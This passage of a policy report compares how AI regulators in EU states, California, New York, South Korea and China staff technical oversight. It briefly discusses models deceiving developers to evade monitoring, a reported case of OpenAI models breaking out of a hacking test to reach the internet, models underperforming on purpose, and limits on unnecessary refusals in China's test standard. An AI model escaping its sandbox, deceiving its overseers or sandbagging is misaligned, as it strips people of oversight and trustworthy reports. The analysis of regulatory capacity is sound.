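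The states' resource reports may be hard to compare. On 25 June 2025, less than six weeks before the reports were due, the Commission sent states a letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. It contains detailed questions about each authority's legal basis and powers, but the Commission requested the resource report in a single sentence, without specifying any figures. A state could comply without disclosing how many engineers it employed. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission should ask every state for the same few figures, including technical staff in post, vacancies and budget.

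### How many states have named their authorities

EU states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Marcelin noted that in March 2026 the Commission's official list included a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 states. This is the authority that deals with Brussels and the public. In the version online that spring, three of the eight contacts, including Spain's, still awaited a final national decision.

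The official list understates progress. It had no entry for Denmark or Finland, although their laws had been in force since August 2025 and January 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives a fuller count for 17 June 2026:

- Nine states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority.
- Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities.
- Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

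When enforcement widened in August, the European Commission said that the success of enforcement would also depend on states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources. Late designation delays hiring, because an authority cannot easily advertise jobs before it knows its tasks.

### Spain's new agency

Spain approved the statute of a dedicated agency, AESIA, in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA's founding plan provided for 41 posts in 2024, with staff costs of about 2.5 million euros and other costs of about the same amount. Only 15 posts were in the two departments for testing and certification, and these included managers and secretaries. Another 17 were in general administration, personnel, finance and law. A new agency has to pay for these functions before it can inspect anything, whereas an existing regulator already has them.

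AESIA advertised 19 permanent jobs in March 2025. Under its *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2025), an exam counted for 60% of the result and qualifications and experience for 40%. The jobs were open to any foreigner living legally in Spain. An Indian engineer in Madrid, for example, could apply, but would not have been eligible for a contract-agent job at the AI Office. AESIA published the list of successful candidates, *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2026), on 1 July 2026, 15 months after advertising the jobs.

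| Type of post | Advertised | Filled |
|---|---|---|
| General graduates | 9 | 8 |
| Computing specialists for AI | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematician for AI | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser on AI innovation | 1 | 1 |
| Specialists in industry, energy and environment, and regulated sectors | 3 | 0 |
| Communications and institutional relations | 2 | 2 |

AESIA filled all five posts that required AI expertise, which is encouraging, though the list does not show how experienced the recruits are. It found nobody for the three posts that required sector knowledge. An inspector of AI in a power station has to understand power stations, so AESIA will need help from the energy regulator or another outside body.

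The agency also buys expertise. In August 2026 the Spanish cabinet allowed it to spend 6.7 million euros on agreements and services between 2026 and 2028, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). Of this, 2 million is for university chairs in AI and 300,000 is for an agreement with CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela. Another 300,000 is for tests in real conditions, and 1.5 million is for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out systems under supervision. The largest item, at 2.25 million, is outside help with management.

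The university money can pay for better test methods and for training, but AESIA's own staff still have to inspect companies and defend their findings.

AESIA's finances and legal position are less settled than its staff list. In July 2025 it still had no budget approved by law, and its ministry was covering its costs, according to the official gazette, BOE (2025). El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to 35 million euros since August 2025. But Spain's AI governance bill was still before parliament in June 2026, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026).

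Other states can already learn from the agency. In September it hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania as part of an EU project on applying the Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

### Ireland's shared experts

Ireland left inspections to existing regulators and named 15 of them as market surveillance authorities in 2025. In July 2026 it added a central body, the AI Office of Ireland, to coordinate them. One of its tasks is to give the other authorities access to technical expertise when they need it, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

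Sharing technical staff makes sense because it requires far fewer people. As a rough calculation, if each of the 15 regulators hired one person for each of the seven fields in Article 70, Ireland would need 105 people, many of whom would have little to do. A central pool with two people per field would need 14. But if several regulators opened difficult cases in the same month, the office would have to decide whose case could wait. Each regulator also needs someone who knows enough to ask the pool for the right help.

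The Irish government's announcement gave no staff number or budget for the AI Office of Ireland. The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, has spent much of his career in professional regulation and holds a diploma in AI. The board includes Shutterstock's senior director of AI and data science, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. Both appointments may help the office, but neither adds staff to carry out inspections.

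Ireland hired consultants from KPMG to plan its new coordinating regulator, under a contract worth 60,000 euros, according to *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan* (2025), a notice from the EU's Publications Office. Consultants suit this kind of task because it ends when they deliver the plan.

Irish politicians and regulators have asked for more lasting expertise. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee recommended that the office have the independence, resources and technical experts it needs, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. Dale Sunderland of the Data Protection Commission, one of the 15 regulators, said the commission needed "both staff and technical expertise" for its new role but that data protection remained its top priority, the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* reports. A shared pool of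 experts cannot solve a shortage of case officers, because a regulator with too few of them may never get as far as asking for an expert.

### Existing regulators in Germany and the Netherlands

Germany plans to give the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, but as of June both houses of parliament still had to pass it. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a sectoral approach for products such as machinery and radio equipment, in which the bodies that already assess these products can also apply to assess the AI in them.

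This already gives Germany some of the kind of knowledge AESIA failed to recruit. An engineer who has tested radio equipment for years knows how it fails and how manufacturers document it, and can learn to check an AI component. That engineer would be less help with the CV-screening tool, where the main difficulties are statistics and discrimination. The Bundesnetzagentur will need different people for such cases, and its AI work will have to compete with its older duties for money and attention.

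A Dutch draft law of April 2026 would spread the work more widely, among ten authorities that include the financial regulators. The Data Protection Authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure would coordinate them. This resembles the Irish design, except that the coordinators would be two existing regulators instead of a new office.

Ireland's design is probably the best for a small state because it makes the most of a few experts, provided the office hires them. In a large state, an existing regulator with its own engineers can probably start sooner than a new agency, though Spain's agency began early enough to make up for some of that delay.

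### Money, experts and the delay

In May 2025 Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss in the European Parliament, warned that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that could pay far more. Riley (2025), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, reports that Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build capacity. Zenner also doubted that governments investing heavily in AI companies would want to enforce rules against them.

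Zenner was right that states would be slow, but the available evidence does not show that a lack of money was the reason. Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta had named their authorities by June 2026, while Germany, France and the Netherlands had not finished doing so. However, naming an authority costs little, so a shortage of money would show more clearly in hiring, and comparable national figures on hiring are not public.

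The warning about experts applies less to inspectors than to the AI Office's model testers, because a good inspector of recruitment software may be a statistician who understands employment law. Such people also have other offers, but a public authority has a better chance of matching those offers. AESIA's plan estimated that a specialist would cost about 73,000 to 77,000 euros a year, and the agency later filled its AI posts.

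The Digital Omnibus then gave the authorities more time by delaying the high-risk rules less than a week before the first of them were due to apply. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a delay of a year.

The new dates fit Zenner's estimate fairly well for states that started building capacity in 2025, since two to three years from his warning ends between May 2027 and May 2028. But the delay also means that applicants rejected by a faulty CV-screening tool must wait another 16 months for the Act's high-risk rules to protect them. Until then, they have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

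States that had not named an authority by the summer of 2026 have little of the extra time left. AESIA took 15 months to get from a job notice to a list of names, and its rules allowed about two more months for paperwork and contracts. At that pace, a state would have needed to advertise by early July 2026 for its inspectors to be at work on 2 December 2027. The six states without an authority in June could still catch up by borrowing experts from other regulators, training with AESIA or asking the EU's Scientific Panel for advice. But they will probably begin enforcing the high-risk rules with very few specialists of their own.

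## Technical staff in AI regulators outside the EU

California, New York, South Korea and China also have binding AI laws, but none is known to have a team of model testers like the AI Office's inside its enforcing body. New York is trying to build one. The others rely more on companies' own reports, research institutes attached to a ministry, or test standards that ordinary officials can apply.

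| Government | Who enforces | What someone must judge | Who supplies the expertise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General | Whether developers' safety reports are true and complete | Mostly the developers | The law requires no model specialists |
| New York | Attorney General and a new office in the financial regulator | The same, plus what detailed rules should require | Two new teams and the developers | Both teams were only starting to hire in autumn 2026 |
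| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Whether developers of the largest systems manage risks properly | Technical institutes attached to the ministry | Very small fines |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Whether a service's data and answers meet content rules | Providers, hired assessors, officials and technical bodies | Little testing of dangerous capabilities |

### California

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the White House opposes state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

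Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Only the state Attorney General can sue developers for breaking the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

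The statute doesn't require either body to employ anyone who knows how to build or test a model. The emergency office runs the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff could understand a report of stolen model weights but would find it harder to judge whether a model had deceived the people monitoring it. The Attorney General's lawyers can hire expert witnesses, but they usually do so after deciding there may be a case, so someone has to notice the problem without the experts' help.

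California's emergency office also has little power to require better reports. The state did not give it broad authority to make rules, according to the law firm DWT's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office therefore can't issue a binding rule that a risk summary must state, for example, how many attempts a model had at each test.

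California may get more outside expertise through independent audits of AI models' safety. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for these audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish as identical to those required in California.

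The important difference is that New York's law creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will register large developers, receive incident reports and make detailed rules.

The department is better suited to this role than it may seem. According to DWT, it has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, so it has experience checking whether companies' security works as they claim. But a bank examiner who can spot a missing access control has probably never had to decide whether a model was underperforming on purpose.

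DIGIT's first full-time employee was a lawyer. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would be deputy director. Gilman also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His experience is useful for setting up a reporting system, but the office would need other people to judge the tests behind the reports, and it had about 100 days to hire them before enforcement began.

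New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team on 17 November. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in her office. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. Hiring was still under way six weeks before the law was due to take effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

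DIGIT can impose penalties for registration failures, including $1,000 a day for not filing. For more serious violations, such as not reporting an incident or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A DIGIT specialist who finds a suspicious report may therefore have to persuade lawyers in another agency to take the case. If ASSET hires its own engineers, it will compete with DIGIT for the same few candidates.

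#### An incident report in New York

The law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. A company often won't know the cause after three days, so the first report may contain little more than a time and a list of affected systems. DIGIT will need someone who can ask for the right logs before the company's computers overwrite them.

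Deciding what counts as an incident will also take technical judgement. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which nobody was reported hurt, shows how difficult this could be. The models broke out of a test of hacking skill, so if the law had been in force, OpenAI could not easily have argued that the test was designed to bring out deception. But exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet isn't necessarily deceiving the developer. To answer the legal question, someone would have to read the logs to see whether the models had hidden what they were doing, and then decide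 how much this added to the risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer might not be able to do this.

The routine work is easier to estimate. Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on a different schedule with the office. If ten companies register, that makes 40 summaries a year. A specialist might need two weeks to read each one carefully, ask questions and check the replies, which adds up to 80 weeks of work a year. DIGIT would need about two full-time specialists for this task, not counting the time needed to investigate incidents and draft rules.

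#### Who pays, and who else can help

New York requires large developers to each pay a share of DIGIT's operating costs, so the office can grow without taking money from other public services, which the AI Office still can't do. But funding doesn't guarantee candidates, as the Commission found when it underspent its staff budget for enforcing the Digital Services Act. The federal government's opposition may also deter some engineers from leaving secure jobs for an office whose law may not survive in court.

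The state also has a new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) reports that the centre will test frontier systems independently. Its researchers will examine, among other things, whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The student newspaper Pipe Dream reported that the university still had to search for faculty and staff, and that the centre would start in temporary premises.

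*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending New York's confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a small state learn about an incident, but the state would still need someone who understood the report. The proposal would be more valuable if the states also shared specialists.

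Few US states seem to have technical staff to spare. In a survey of state technology chiefs, which StateScoop reported in November, 75% saw insufficient staffing as a major challenge. The survey concerned states' own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about regulators, but a state that can't staff its own AI projects will probably struggle to supervise AI companies such as OpenAI.

### South Korea

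South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it and also promotes the country's AI industry. Under the government's enforcement decree, the Act's heaviest safety duties apply only to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no system that met all these conditions.

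A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and have a way to detect and respond to accidents. It must then send the results to the ministry.

The Korean AI Safety Institute can help the ministry judge these results. It opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The institute studies AI risks and develops ways to evaluate models, and the Basic Act gives it a legal basis. The Telecommunications Technology Association writes standards and certifies products. Both bodies employ their own staff, so the ministry does not have to recruit every tester into the civil service.

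The ministry still makes the decisions. It can demand documents, send officials to inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company unsure whether its product counts as "high-impact" AI, such as software used in medical care or hiring, can ask the ministry to decide, and the ministry can consult outside experts.

This arrangement makes Korean safety researchers harder to classify than British ones, whose findings no regulator routinely acts on. If a Korean researcher concludes that a company's tests were inadequate, that conclusion may be the main evidence for a ministry order. Under the criteria used for the AI Office, the researcher's work counts as regulatory technical work when the ministry relies on it and as ordinary research otherwise.

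The two kinds of work can conflict. At the institute's opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for companies, not a regulator. That description can help persuade a company to share an unreleased model, but the company may be less willing to share another if the ministry has used the results against it.

Weak penalties currently limit what this expertise can achieve. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Better testers would help the ministry write a more convincing order, but a large company could ignore the order and easily afford the fine, and would probably worry more about public criticism from the ministry.

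### China

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC's provincial office reviews the filing first, then its national office. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

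A technical standard describes the assessment in unusual detail. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published it in February 2024, and a national standard succeeded it in November 2025. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, including content that opposes the state's "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of business secrets or personal rights. It set numerical targets for the training data and for the finished model:

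- People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The provider must have at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should.

The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot avoid every question about politics. A model that refuses 30 of 300 permitted questions fails, even if it refuses every forbidden one.

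The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, but the CAC doesn't have to accept the result. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials from the CAC's local offices were reviewing training data and testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. Staff at one company said that officials had carried out the review in the company's conference room.

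Several technical bodies support the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260, a standards committee, turns broad legal duties into tests, and CNCERT, a cybersecurity centre under the CAC, helped draft TC260's framework for managing AI risks. China publishes much less than the EU about how such bodies recruit their experts or how many of those experts work on models, so it is hard to say whether the bodies are short of staff.

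The standard reduces the need for specialists because its targets already reflect their judgement. An official in any province can count unacceptable answers without knowing how to train a model. The EU's Code of Practice has no such targets, so the AI Office has to make those judgements itself.

Fixed numerical targets have drawbacks too. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, and a company can train it on questions like those in the test. The targets also measure the wrong thing for some dangers. The 2024 standard included an instruction for providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or help make biological weapons, but the numerical tests mostly concern the content of answers. A chatbot could pass them all and still be very good at finding flaws in a hospital's software, which testers would discover only by giving it tools and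 letting it try.

### Where the expertise sits

#### With the companies

Relying on companies' reports makes sense because developers know their own models best. A state can also start quickly because it needs only a law and a secure inbox. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Other lawmakers seem to agree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.

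A developer's report can be honest and still wrong, and California and New York penalise false or missing information much more clearly than poor science. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. It gives the model a short written quiz, the model does badly, and the company truthfully reports that it found no serious danger. A specialist might see at once that the quiz was too easy to misread or that the model needed better instructions, but the Attorney General would have little basis to sue, because the company kept its promise and made no false statement.

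Independent audits could catch some of these mistakes. Illinois has enacted a law that requires them, which California and New York have not, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would add audits by state-licensed firms in New York, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Licensing is a good idea because the state could take away a lenient auditor's licence, but it would need staff who can recognise a bad audit to identify one.

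#### Inside the regulator

An in-house specialist can read a report, help a lawyer draft a question the same day, and see the confidential reply, without anyone having to arrange a contract or explain the case to another organisation. The specialist also learns how each company writes its reports, so a sudden change in wording is easier to notice. New York's plan for technical staff in the Attorney General's office has these advantages, and the same staff can also help decide whether to sue.

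The main weakness is that the law can take effect before the regulator has hired specialists. New York could receive its first incident report on 1 January 2027, when a lawyer may be the only person available to read it. DIGIT could borrow testers from a university for its first year while it hires permanent staff, which would be safer than quickly filling the posts with people who have only managed compliance programmes.

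#### In an attached institute

Scientists may prefer working at a research institute to working at a ministry because they can publish, work with other specialists and avoid spending much of their time on procedure. An institute can also keep expensive equipment and rare skills in use between cases. For a country like South Korea, which may have only a few companies to supervise at the highest level, using an institute is probably better value than putting a complete testing team inside the ministry.

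The institute's expertise is only useful if it reaches the person who signs the order. A ministry official who doesn't understand evaluations may ask the institute whether a model is "safe", receive a long, heavily qualified report, and rely on the most convenient part. One or two technical staff inside the ministry could help by asking narrower questions, such as whether the company's test gave the model enough attempts. The institute and the ministry should also agree in advance which results can be used as evidence, so that companies know the terms before they share a model.

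New York will soon face the same problem with the Binghamton centre. The RAISE Act lets the financial regulator share incident reports with other government bodies. Binghamton is a public university, so the regulator could argue that its centre qualifies, but developers may object to academics reading their confidential reports. If the centre can't see the reports, its researchers will be able to test commercial models but not help with reported incidents.
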